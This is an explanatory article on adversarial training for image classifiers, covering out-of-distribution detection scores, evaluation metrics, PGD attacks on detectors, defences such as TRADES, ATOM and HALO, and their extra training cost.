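# The costs of adversarial training for uncertainty: training time, out-of-distribution detection and clean accuracy

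## Uncertainty scores, unfamiliar inputs and adversarial training

Adversarial training is a way of training machine-learning models in which, at every step, an algorithm finds the small change to each input that most increases the model's error, and the model trains on the altered inputs. Researchers developed it for image classifiers, which an attacker can fool with changes too slight for a person to notice. They also use it to protect a model's uncertainty scores, especially its ability to flag unfamiliar inputs, accepting slower training and some loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs.

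A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, with no option for "none of these". CIFAR-10 is a standard research collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, including horses, ships and trucks. A classifier trained on it will still give a handwritten digit one of those ten labels, often with high confidence. A new photograph of a horse is an in-distribution (ID) input for this classifier, because it resembles the training images and belongs to one of their classes. The digit is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, which belongs to none of the classes and which a detector should flag. Some OOD inputs are much harder to detect than others. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) follows the usual division into near-OOD images, which look like the training data but show other things, and far-OOD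 images, which also look different.

Failing to detect an out-of-distribution (OOD) input can cause harm. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) gives the example of foreign material on a food-sorting line, which might cause allergic reactions. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) describes a diagnostic model that confidently classifies difficult cases that it should pass to a doctor.

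### From logits to an OOD score

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. Logits can take any value, so the softmax function converts them into probabilities. For logits z₁ to z_K, the probability of class k is

`p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))`

For three classes with logits 5, 1 and 0, the exponentials are 148.4, 2.7 and 1. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007. The largest probability is the model's reported confidence.

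The simplest OOD score is 1 minus that confidence, the maximum softmax probability. The example above scores 0.024, which is low and marks the input as familiar. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability as a baseline but warned against interpreting it literally. Because the exponential in softmax grows so fast, a small lead in the logits becomes a large lead in probability. Their digit classifier assigned random noise an average confidence of 91%. The score is still useful because OOD inputs tend to receive lower confidence than correctly classified ID inputs, even when both confidences are high.

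Entropy, H = −Σ p_k log p_k, uses all the probabilities instead of only the largest. It is zero when one class has all the probability and log K when all K classes are equally likely. The example has an entropy of 0.13, and the maximum is 1.10.

Both of these scores discard something. Add 5 to each logit, making them 10, 6 and 5, and the softmax probabilities do not change at all, because the common factor cancels. The overall size of the logits is lost. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, recover it with the energy score

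`E = −log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))`

which is −5.02 for the first set of logits and −10.02 for the second. Ordinary training lowers the energy of training inputs, since it pushes up the logit of the correct class, so a high energy suggests an unfamiliar input. Liu and colleagues illustrate the gain with a CIFAR-10 photograph and an image of a house number. The softmax confidences are 1.0 and 0.99, which hardly separates them, while the energies are −11.19 and −7.11.

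A different family of scores ignores the logits and looks one layer earlier, at the list of numbers, or feature vector z, from which the network computes them. Training images of one class tend to form a cluster there, and an input far from every cluster is suspect. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) measures "far" by the Mahalanobis distance. In the version that Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, write out, the method fits a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to each class, with its own mean μ_k and one covariance matrix Σ for all classes, and computes

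`D_k = (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)`

The OOD score is the smallest D_k over all classes. The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the training features vary little. All classes share one Σ because a single class often has too few examples to estimate its own, as *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains.

Here a high OOD score always means an unfamiliar input, though many papers define scores that are high for familiar inputs. A detector flags every input whose score exceeds a threshold τ. All four scores give post-hoc detectors, meaning they work on a trained model without retraining. Krumpl and colleagues note that such detectors are simple to deploy, leave ID accuracy unchanged, and need no OOD examples in advance. The last advantage matters because nobody knows beforehand which OOD inputs will appear, or how often.

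### Measuring a detector: AUROC, FPR95 and calibration error

Suppose a detector uses 1 minus the confidence as its score and gives the following scores to five ID and five OOD inputs (the numbers are invented).

| Inputs | OOD scores |
|---|---|
| ID | 0.01, 0.03, 0.08, 0.22, 0.45 |
| OOD | 0.05, 0.30, 0.50, 0.60, 0.75 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random ID input. Five inputs of each kind give 25 pairs. The OOD input at 0.05 scores higher than two ID inputs, the one at 0.30 scores higher than four, and the other three score higher than all five. The OOD input therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, for an AUROC of 84%. Random guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gives 100%.

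FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With five ID inputs, accepting at least 95% means accepting all of them, so the threshold must be 0.45. Two OOD inputs, at 0.05 and 0.30, fall below it, so FPR95 is 40%.

Neither number depends on how common OOD inputs are, though that frequency matters to anyone running the detector. At the 95% threshold, the detector rejects one ID input in twenty, so 10,000 ID inputs produce 500 false alarms whether the stream also contains five OOD inputs or five thousand. Hendrycks and Gimpel note more generally that AUROC is not ideal when one group greatly outnumbers the other.

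Expected calibration error (ECE) concerns something else: whether stated confidence on ID inputs matches actual accuracy. If a model gives 100 predictions a confidence of 0.8 each, about 80 should be right. To measure the mismatch, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, sort n predictions into bins of equal width by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin:

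`ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|`

The five ID inputs in the table have confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.92, 0.78 and 0.55. Suppose the model is right on all but the last, and the bins have width 0.2. The top bin holds three predictions with average confidence 0.96 and accuracy 1, a gap of 0.04. The next bin has a gap of 0.22 and the one below it a gap of 0.55. Weighted by 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5, these gaps give an ECE of about 0.18, though five predictions are far too few for a real estimate. Because ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, an overconfident model and an underconfident one can have the same ECE.

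Calibration can change without affecting detection AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every confidence, on ID and OOD inputs alike, leaves this detector's AUROC unchanged but makes the stated confidences on ID inputs badly wrong.

### Adversarial examples and the min-max objective

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has added a small change δ, chosen to make the model fail. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size δ may have, measured in a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm limits each pixel value separately. A common ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, which lets each colour value in an image move by at most 8 of its 255 steps. Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that images do not change perceptibly at that size. The ℓ2 norm limits the total change, calculated as the square root of the summed squares of the individual changes. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072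 values, so moving every one of them by 8/255 produces an ℓ2 change of about 1.74. Because the same change has a different size in each norm, a budget is meaningful only when its norm is given.

Changes this small can do harm because they add up over thousands of pixels. Over a short distance, the loss (the number that training tries to reduce) is almost a linear function of the pixels, so an attacker who moves each pixel by ε in its most harmful direction raises the loss by roughly ε times the sum of all the pixels' sensitivities.

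Adversarial training builds this attacker into the training objective. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that most later work uses:

`min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ), y) ]`

Here f is the network, θ its weights, x an input, y its correct label and L the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is large when the correct class gets little probability. E is the average over the training data. The inner maximum finds the allowed change to an input that raises the loss most. The outer minimum adjusts the weights to make the average of this worst-case loss small. Without the inner maximum, the formula describes standard training.

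The formula is appealing because a small worst-case loss would mean that no change within the budget fools the model, whatever method the attacker uses. This guarantee covers only the budget and norm in the formula, and it holds only as far as the inner search finds the worst case. No practical algorithm is guaranteed to find it for a deep network.

### Projected gradient descent, line by line

The usual inner search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Despite the name it climbs, since it is looking for a higher loss. With k steps it is PGD-k, and one step reads

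`x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(x_old), y)) )`

where α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the budget. In order, the algorithm does this:

1. It starts from the original input plus a random change within the budget.
2. It runs the altered input through the network and back. This forward-backward pass yields the gradient ∇ₓL, which gives, for each pixel value, the direction in which the loss rises and how steeply.
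3. It keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel value by α in that direction. Under an ℓ∞ limit each value has its own allowance, so there is no reason to move the less sensitive ones by less.
4. It projects: any value that has strayed more than ε from the original goes back to the edge of the allowed range, and any value outside the valid pixel range goes back inside it.
5. It returns to the second line, with a fresh gradient at the new point, until it has taken k steps.

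For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with ε = 8, α = 2 and k = 7 on the 0–255 pixel scale. A pixel with value 100 may therefore range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 103 and the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 105, 107 and then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108. It stays there unless the gradient's sign flips at a later step, which moves it back to 106. Seven steps of 2 are more than a pixel needs to get from the centre of its range to the edge, and the extra steps let the search change course as the gradient changes.

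When the search ends, the training algorithm makes one more forward-backward pass to update the weights on the altered batch. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies treating the altered inputs as ordinary training data. It shows that the gradient at the worst-case input can be used to reduce the worst-case loss. The theorem's assumptions do not strictly hold for neural networks, because their loss surfaces have kinks and the inner search finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues point to their training runs, in which the worst-case loss still fell steadily.

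### Two ways to attack a detector

An attacker can target the OOD score instead of the label. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) defines two such attacks. An ID→OOD attack looks for a δ within the budget that raises a normal input's score above the threshold τ. An OOD→ID attack looks for a δ that lowers an unfamiliar input's score to τ or below.

Their example uses a CIFAR-10 horse and a handwritten 4. Without added noise, the detector accepts the horse, which is then labeled, and rejects the 4. With faint noise added to each picture, a person still sees a horse and a 4, but the detector rejects the horse and accepts the 4, which the classifier assigns to one of its ten classes. In a self-driving car with the same detector, the ID→OOD attack would make a clear road look abnormal, and the car would slow down unnecessarily. The OOD→ID attack would make dense fog look like ordinary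 conditions, and the car would keep its speed.

Both attacks use PGD with a different objective from the usual one. For scores that measure how evenly the probabilities spread, Lyons Keenan and colleagues use the average log-probability over all classes, which is highest when every class is equally likely. Maximizing it makes an in-distribution input, such as a horse, look unfamiliar, and minimizing it makes an OOD input, such as a 4, look familiar. The attacker doesn't need a correct label, which an OOD input doesn't have. Distance scores need their own attack, and testing them with the softmax attack can make a detector look more robust than it is.

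Suppose an OOD→ID attack lowers the five OOD scores in the table of invented scores to 0.00, 0.02, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. The OOD input now has the higher score in only 7 of the 25 pairs, so AUROC drops from 84% to 28%, and every OOD input is accepted as ID at the old threshold. The detector is now worse than chance because it usually ranks the attacker's inputs as more familiar than the genuine ones. Real detectors fail in the same way. Stoica and colleagues drove the AUROC of standard post-hoc scores far below 50% with changes of at most 8/255 per pixel. An attacker who alters both ID and OOD inputs does still more damage, because the two groups of scores move towards and then past each other.

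This is the argument for adversarial training. The min-max objective above defends the predicted label, and several later objectives also train on adversarially perturbed outliers to defend the detector. Either way, the model has to be retrained, and avoiding that is the main convenience of a post-hoc detector.

Adversarial training takes several times longer than standard training, because every step of the inner search for adversarial inputs needs its own forward-backward pass. The trained model often detects unattacked OOD inputs less reliably than a standard model does, and it is less accurate on clean ID inputs.

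## Choosing which inputs to attack during training

Standard adversarial training attacks only in-distribution (ID) images. Training a robust out-of-distribution (OOD) detector can involve attacking ID images, OOD images, or both. The least computationally demanding design adds one gradient step to ordinary training. The most demanding designs attack two sets of images at once and need a second model.

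### One attack step in a deep ensemble

A deep ensemble is a set of networks, often five, that start from different random weights and train separately. Its prediction is the average of their probabilities. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed such ensembles as a source of better uncertainty estimates and added an adversarial ingredient. For a training input x with label y, the algorithm computes

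`x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(x, y))`

and then adjusts the weights to reduce

`ℓ(x, y) + ℓ(x_adv, y)`

where ℓ is the ordinary training loss. This one-step search, the fast gradient sign method, is PGD with a single full-sized step and no random start. The recommended ε is 1% of the input range, or 2.55 on the 0–255 pixel scale, about a third of the common budget of 8.

Adversarial training is meant to smooth a network's predictions, so that they don't jump between an input x and points very close to it. If each of an input's D values can move up or down, there are 2^D directions to check. That is too many for any image, so the method checks only the direction in which the loss appears to rise fastest.

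The effect of the adversarial term depended on the dataset. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, it improved accuracy and the quality of predicted probabilities at every ensemble size, and it worked better than a step in a random direction. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, it helped a single network slightly, and the benefit shrank as the ensemble grew. On ten regression datasets, where the network predicts a number and a variance, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found no significant gain. On the naval propulsion dataset, a single network's negative log-likelihood (lower is better) got worse, from −5.65 to −4.08. Their pseudocode marks the adversarial step as optional.

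All of these tests used unaltered inputs, so they don't measure protection from an attacker. Ensembling alone improved uncertainty estimates in every case tested. Someone who wants better uncertainty estimates and expects no attacker can reasonably drop the adversarial term and keep the ensemble.

### Attacking only in-distribution inputs

TRADES, a widely used alternative to the standard min-max objective, keeps the clean image in the loss and adds a penalty for instability. As Lyons Keenan and colleagues write it, the loss for one image is

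`CE(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(f(x), f(x + δ))`

CE is the cross-entropy between the prediction and the correct label. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p_k log(p_k / q_k), which is zero when the distributions p and q are identical and grows as they become more different. The inner search looks for the change to the image that moves the prediction furthest from the clean prediction, regardless of the label. The weight β sets the importance of stability relative to accuracy on clean images.

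If a two-class model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.6 after an attack, standard adversarial training computes its loss from the attacked prediction alone, −ln 0.6 = 0.51. TRADES computes the loss on the clean prediction, −ln 0.9 = 0.11, and adds β times the divergence between the clean and attacked predictions, which is 0.23. With β = 3 the total is 0.78, most of it from the divergence term.

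The KL term needs no label, so it can also be applied to unlabeled images, though neither loss includes any in its usual form. OSAD (Open-Set Adversarial Defense) also attacks only ID images. It adds denoising layers and a second task of reconstructing the clean image from the attacked one, which are meant to compensate. Its developers tested it with attacks on the predicted label. Azizmalayeri and colleagues repeated the test on CIFAR-10 and found a detection AUROC of 81% under attacks on the label, but 54% under attacks on the detector.

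### Attacking only outliers

Outlier exposure trains the model to be unsure about images outside the training classes. It adds `λ · KL(f(x_out), U)` to the ordinary loss, where x_out is one of these extra images and U is the uniform distribution over the K classes. The extra images are usually called outliers, to distinguish them from the OOD inputs the model sees after training. The method detects clean OOD images well but fails when they are attacked. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports an FPR95 of 3.7% on clean OOD images and 99.9% on attacked ones.

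The obvious repair is to attack the outliers during training. ACET (adversarial confidence enhancing training), which Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, introduced, does so with noise images. For a noise image z, the added term is

`λ · max over ‖u − z‖∞ ≤ ε of [ max over k of log p_k(u) ]`

The inner search looks near the noise image z for the point where the network is most confident in any class, and training then lowers the confidence there. Half of the noise images are training photographs with their pixels shuffled, and the rest are random values. All of them are blurred and then stretched back to full contrast. The search has a large budget and can change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a 0–1 scale, or about 76 of 255 steps. Noise still looks like noise after a change that large, but a photograph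 might become unrecognizable.

Hein and colleagues compared ACET with standard training and with training on the same loss without the attack. The numbers below are for CIFAR-10, where the lowest possible average confidence is 0.10.

| Training | Confidence on noise | Confidence on attacked noise | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.83 | 1.00 | 8.87% |
| Clean noise as outliers | 0.10 | 0.99 | 8.87% |
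| ACET (attacked noise) | 0.10 | 0.11 | 8.44% |

Training on clean noise fixed the classifier's predictions on noise images but barely changed its predictions on images close to them. ACET fixed both without lowering accuracy, because the classifier never had to fit attacked ID images. It did little for harder cases. With CIFAR-100, a similar set of small photographs with different classes, as the OOD data, AUROC was 85% with ACET and 86% with standard training. Later restatements of ACET, including the one by Lyons Keenan and colleagues, use real images as outliers and push the classifier's predictions on them towards U.

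ATOM adds a class for "none of these". The network has K + 1 outputs, the OOD score is the probability of the last one, and the loss is

`CE(F(x), y) + λ · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of CE(F(x_out + δ), K + 1)`

where F(x) is the vector of K + 1 probabilities. The inner search tries to lower the "none of these" probability of an outlier. The algorithm attacks half of each minibatch and leaves the other half clean, so that the detector keeps working on ordinary images.

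ATOM also selects its outliers, because most images in a large random collection look nothing like the training data, and a detector learns little from repeatedly rejecting them. Before each epoch, the algorithm draws 400,000 candidates, uses the current model to score how much each resembles the training data, and sorts them from most to least similar. It skips the first fraction q of the list and takes the next 100,000. For CIFAR-10, q is 0.125, so it skips the 50,000 candidates that are hardest to distinguish from the training data. For CIFAR-100, q is 0.5.

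When Chen and colleagues replaced the selected outliers with random ones in their ablation, FPR95 under attack rose by about 24 points on CIFAR-10 and 32 on CIFAR-100. When they kept the selection but dropped the attack from training, FPR95 under attack rose by 79 points on CIFAR-10, although results on clean OOD images were comparable.

The same idea can be applied to ID inputs. In *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, Yang, Peracchio and colleagues (2025) train an ECG classifier by attacking only the 30% of training samples with the highest entropy at each iteration. They aimed to improve classification from small datasets, so their work provides no evidence about OOD detection.

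ACET and ATOM leave ID inputs unprotected. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured ATOM's AUROC at 91% on clean inputs, 50% under OOD→ID attacks and 3% under ID→OOD attacks.

### Attacking both sets

ALOE, from the group that developed ATOM, attacks everything. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, give the loss as

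`max over δ of CE(f(x + δ), y) + λ · max over δ of CE(f(x_out + δ), U)`

with a separate search for each image. The ID term is standard adversarial training. The outlier term looks for the change that makes an outlier's prediction least uniform, then pushes that prediction back towards U. RATIO uses the same loss with an ℓ2 budget instead of an ℓ∞ one.

Chen and colleagues also tried attacking only the ID images, with and without clean outliers in the loss, and found both variants weaker than ALOE. Azizmalayeri and colleagues point out that Chen and colleagues used a budget of only 1/255 on CIFAR-10. They retrained the methods at 8/255 and scored them by softmax confidence. Under OOD→ID attacks, ALOE reached an AUROC of 54% and the variant with clean outliers reached 53%. Under ID→OOD attacks, ALOE reached 66% and the variant 54%. Attacking the outliers during training therefore helped mostly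 against attacks on ID images, the opposite of what the loss would suggest.

Azizmalayeri and colleagues thought the weak point was the outlier set, which can never resemble everything the detector will meet. Their method, ATD (Adversarially Trained Discriminator), manufactures more outliers during training. It has three parts:

- A feature extractor h, which is a classifier that has already gone through adversarial training, with its last layer removed. Its weights stay fixed.
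- A discriminator D, which reads the features and outputs a number near 1 for ID inputs and near 0 for OOD ones.
- A generator G, which turns random numbers v into artificial features and trains to make D mistake them for ID features.

The objective, which D tries to raise and G tries to lower, is

`E[log min D(h(x + δ))] + α · E[log(1 − max D(h(x_out + δ)))] + (1 − α) · E[log(1 − D(G(v)))]`

The min and max search over δ for the version of an ID image that D scores as least in-distribution and the version of a real outlier that it scores as most in-distribution. The weight α, set to 0.5, balances real and generated outliers. The generated ones are not attacked, since G already builds them to fool D, and attacking them further lowered AUROC in experiments. G produces features instead of images because features have far fewer dimensions, which makes them easier to imitate well.

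ATD depends heavily on its robust feature extractor. With both ID and OOD images under attack, ATD's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 69%. This fell to 3% with a standard model as the extractor, and to 51% when D was trained without attacks. A practitioner who wants to use ATD therefore needs a good adversarially trained classifier first.

### HALO: a stability penalty on both sets

HALO applies the TRADES idea to ID images and outliers alike. Its loss is ℓ_ID + η · ℓ_OE, averaged over the two datasets, with

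`ℓ_ID = CE(f(x), y) + β₁ · max KL(f(x), f(x + δ)) + γ · CE(f(x_h), y_h)`

`ℓ_OE = KL(f(x_out), U) + β₂ · max KL(f(x_out), f(x_out + δ))`

The first term of each line sets the target prediction on a clean image, which is the correct label for an ID image and maximum uncertainty for an outlier. Since KL(f, U) = log K − H(f), lowering this divergence raises the entropy H. With ten classes, log K is 2.30, so an outlier whose prediction has an entropy of 2.0 contributes 0.30.

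The stability terms for ID images and outliers are identical but simulate opposite attacks. Once training is under way, the prediction for a clean ID image is nearly certain, so the perturbation that changes it most makes it less certain, which is an ID→OOD attack. The prediction for a clean outlier is nearly uniform, so the perturbation that changes it most makes it more certain, which is an OOD→ID attack. KL is stricter than the detector needs, because it also penalises shifts between classes that leave the entropy unchanged. Lyons Keenan and colleagues chose it for simplicity and found that it worked.

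The remaining term, the helper, is meant to limit the loss of ordinary accuracy. Adversarial training tends to push the boundaries between classes further from the training images than the budget requires. The helper input x_h = x + 2δ is the image with twice the adversarial change, and its label y_h is the class that a standard model, trained beforehand, predicts for x + δ. Training on these pairs makes the network stable within the budget and less stable beyond it. The default weights are η = 2, γ = 0.5 and β₁ = β₂ = 3.

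### Four models in two dimensions

Lyons Keenan and colleagues built a problem whose inputs are points on a plane, to see what each choice of attack protects. Class 0 fills a square with x from 0 to 3 and y from 1.5 to 4.5. Class 1 fills a square diagonally below it, with x from −3 to 0 and y from −4.5 to −1.5. The outliers fill two more squares, one at the upper left (x from −7 to −4, y from 4 to 7) and one at the lower right (x from 4 to 7, y from −7 to −4). An attacker may move either coordinate of a point by up to 1.5.

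Training used 1,000 random points from each class and 1,000 from the outlier squares. The network had two hidden layers of 64 units. The detector flagged any point where the network's confidence fell below 0.9. All four models used the outlier exposure loss and differed only in which stability terms they added.

| Model | Points attacked in training | Attacks on ID points | Attacks on outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
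| a | None | Succeed | Succeed |
| b | ID only | Fail | Succeed |
| c | Outliers only | Succeed | Fail |
| d | Both | Fail | Fail |

Model a made no classification or detection errors on clean points. Model b assigned the right class to every point an attacker could reach from either class square, but it accepted as familiar some points reachable from the outlier squares. Model c resisted attacks that started from the outlier squares but not all those that started from the class squares. Only model d resisted both kinds of attack.

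The geometry explains why protection in one direction does not carry over to the other. The strip between the class 0 square and the upper-left outlier square is 4 units wide, and the detector's boundary lies where the network's prediction changes from confident to unsure within it. To stop attacks on class 0, the boundary must be at least 1.5 units from class 0. Model b's training requires only this, so its boundary can be 3 units from class 0, which is 1 unit from the outliers and within an attacker's reach. To stop attacks on the outliers, the boundary must be at least 1.5 units from them. Model c's training requires only this, so its boundary can be half a unit from class 0. Meeting both requirements puts the boundary between 1.5 and 2.5 units from class 0, and model d's boundary lies in that range.

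That solution exists because the squares were placed far enough apart. If the strip were 2 units wide, no boundary could be 1.5 units from both sides, and improving robustness to one attack would reduce robustness to the other. In a two-dimensional example by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, attacking the ID points during training widened the accepted region around them, while attacking the outliers tightened it. They concluded that the two kinds of robustness may conflict. The conflict is probably worst for near-OOD images, because they resemble the training data.

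Model b's design also works better on real images than the toy example suggests. On CIFAR-100 images, Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that the AUROC of TRADES, which trains on no outliers, fell from 72% on clean inputs to 59% under OOD→ID attacks, while ALOE's fell from 74% to 54%. This may be because photographs share edges, textures and shapes, so a network that becomes less sensitive to small changes in one set of photographs also becomes less sensitive to them in others. The toy example's points on a plane have no such shared features. ATOM's AUROC was 3% under ID→OOD attacks, so little robustness seems to carry over in the other direction.

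### Attacks on the uncertainty of robust classifiers

Many teams already have a classifier adversarially trained to protect its labels and want to know whether its uncertainty is protected too. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller et al., 2024) tested 23 such models from RobustBench, a public collection that ranks classifiers by robust accuracy. Fifteen were trained on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs in 1,000 classes.

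For each image they ran PGD twice, for 150 steps, once to push the entropy of the prediction as high as possible and once to push it as low as possible. The difference between the results is the uncertainty span, the range of entropies within an attacker's reach:

`span(x) = H(f(x + δ_up)) − H(f(x + δ_down))`

A small span means that the attacker has little control over the stated uncertainty.

They also offer a theoretical reason to expect small spans. Suppose there are two classes, unlimited data, and a true probability z that an input belongs to class A. Standard training settles on a prediction of z. Now let an attacker shift the predicted probability by up to s in either direction, and train against that attacker. The expected loss is

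`−z · log(p − s) − (1 − z) · log(1 − p − s)`

and setting its derivative with respect to p to zero gives

`p = z − s(2z − 1)`

With z = 0.9 and s = 0.2, the prediction is 0.74 instead of 0.9, and the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.57. Adversarial training produces an underconfident model, so an attacker who wants to make it look certain must lower the entropy by more. An attacker who wants to make it look unsure must push the input towards the boundary between the classes, where entropy peaks, and adversarial training is designed to keep inputs away from that boundary.

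The second half of this argument depends heavily on there being two classes. With ten, an input can have very high entropy without being near a change of label: a prediction of 0.19 for one class and 0.09 for each of the others is almost uniform, but the top class is still about twice as likely as any other. So a model with robust labels may not have robust entropy, and Ledda and colleagues describe their theory as a compass rather than a final account.

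The measurements support the claim about underconfidence well. On clean images, 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 models and seven of the eight ImageNet models were underconfident. The most underconfident, a CIFAR-10 model, had confidence about 39 points below its accuracy. Attacks that lowered entropy made only five of the CIFAR-10 models and four of the ImageNet models overconfident. This resistance to overconfidence is useful, but a model with a 39-point gap is badly calibrated even before an attack.

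The average span on CIFAR-10 ranged from 0.34 to 0.92 across models, where the maximum possible entropy is 2.30. This excludes one model whose architecture defeats gradient-based attacks, which makes the test unreliable. The model with the smallest span was 39 points underconfident, so a narrow span can simply mean that a model is unsure about everything. The model with the largest span had a robust accuracy of 64%, well above that of several models with smaller spans. Ledda and colleagues found only a slight correlation between robust accuracy and robust uncertainty, so a team choosing a model from a leaderboard should measure the span separately.

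They then tested detection on six CIFAR-10 models, with entropy as the OOD score. The OOD images were either handwritten digits or photographs from ten CIFAR-100 classes, and the attack lowered their entropy within a budget of 8/255. For five of the models, AUROC on the photographs fell from about 82–84% to 64–68%. On the digits it fell by only 3 to 9 points, but it started at 60–78%. Detection by undefended models can fail completely under such attacks, so these classifiers do have real protection, even though their training included no outlier term.

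The sixth model had the largest span. Its AUROC fell only from 94% to 91% on digits, but on the photographs it fell from 84% to 35%, well below chance. A team that tested it only on digits would have thought it the best of the six.

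## Estimating and reducing the extra training time

A team can estimate the extra training time before training, because the training recipe determines how many forward-backward passes adversarial training needs for each weight update. Faster searches for adversarial examples need as few as one or two passes per update. On CIFAR-10 the best of them nearly match a full search, but training with them can collapse partway through a run with no sign of it in the training loss.

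### Counting the passes

PGD-k makes k search passes and one update pass per batch, or k + 1 in total, compared with one for standard training. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) give the cost this way in *Adversarial Training for Free!*. Other sources leave out the update pass. In *Fast Is Better Than Free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) write that training with N steps is typically N times slower than standard training. The omission hardly matters for PGD-10, where it changes the count from 11 passes to 10. It would halve the estimate for a one-step search, but Wong and colleagues count both passes in that case.

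The algorithm has to search for perturbations to the outliers separately, because a perturbation that makes a horse look unfamiliar doesn't help make a brick wall look familiar. This adds k search passes and then an update pass on the outlier batch. If that batch is as large as the ID batch, the total doubles to 2(k + 1). If it is half as large, the total rises by half.

Every further version of an image in the loss adds another pass. TRADES, for example, trains on the clean image and the attacked one together, so its update costs two passes instead of one. With ID and outlier batches of equal size, the count per weight update is:

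| Training method | Passes | With PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 1 |
| Outlier exposure, no attack | 2 | 2 |
| Standard adversarial training | k + 1 | 11 |
| TRADES | k + 2 | 12 |
| Attack on outliers only (ACET) | k + 2 | 12 |
| Attack on both sets (ALOE) | 2k + 2 | 22 |
| HALO | 2k + 5 | 25 |

Some methods need computation that this count leaves out. Before each epoch, ATOM scores candidate outliers, which takes as many forward passes as eight sweeps through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. In *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020) search for a whole distribution of harmful perturbations around each image. They estimate each gradient step from s random samples, which makes the search about s times slower than PGD. They also train a second network to produce the distributions with less computation.

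### A worked budget for HALO

HALO's published settings show how quickly the passes add up. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs. Each step used 128 ID images and 128 outliers, with PGD-10 as the inner search. The minimum count is

`50,000 / 128 ≈ 391 steps per epoch`

`391 × 50 = 19,550 steps`

`19,550 × 2 × (10 + 1) = 430,100 passes`

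Standard training for the same number of steps needs 19,550 passes, so the ratio is 22.

HALO's loss has more terms than this minimum covers. Each update takes three passes instead of one on the ID side, for the clean, attacked and helper images, and two on the outlier side, for the clean and attacked images. That gives 25 passes per step and 488,750 in total.

Each step also needs three forward runs without a backward pass. Two produce the clean predictions that the searches move away from, and the third produces the helper label from a standard model. A forward run takes roughly a third as long as a full pass, so the three together add about one full pass per step. Training the standard model beforehand adds 19,550 passes. The total is about 528,000 passes, or 27 times as many as plain training.

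The ratio depends on which method HALO replaces. Outlier exposure without attacks takes two passes per step, so for a team that would otherwise use it, HALO multiplies training time by 13 or 14, not 27.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues report that adversarial training took about 1 hour 15 minutes on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). At the same speed per pass, standard training would take about three minutes. Adversarial training can therefore take many times longer than standard training and still be quick when the network and the images are small. Training time grows quickly with more demanding recipes, though. The group's version with extra, automatically labelled images ran for 400 epochs and took about 23 hours.

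Tuning multiplies the training time again. HALO has four loss weights, and tuning them one at a time, with five values each and three runs per value, would take 60 runs, or 75 hours on the same GPU.

### Predicted and measured times

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples*, timed adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with searches of different lengths:

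| Inner search | PGD-1 | PGD-3 | PGD-5 | PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time (minutes) | 435 | 785 | 1,140 | 2,027 |

Training time rises almost linearly with the number of PGD steps, by about 177 minutes per step. In the PGD-10 run, the search for adversarial examples took 1,813 of the 2,027 minutes, or 89%, close to the 10/11 (91%) expected from the number of passes.

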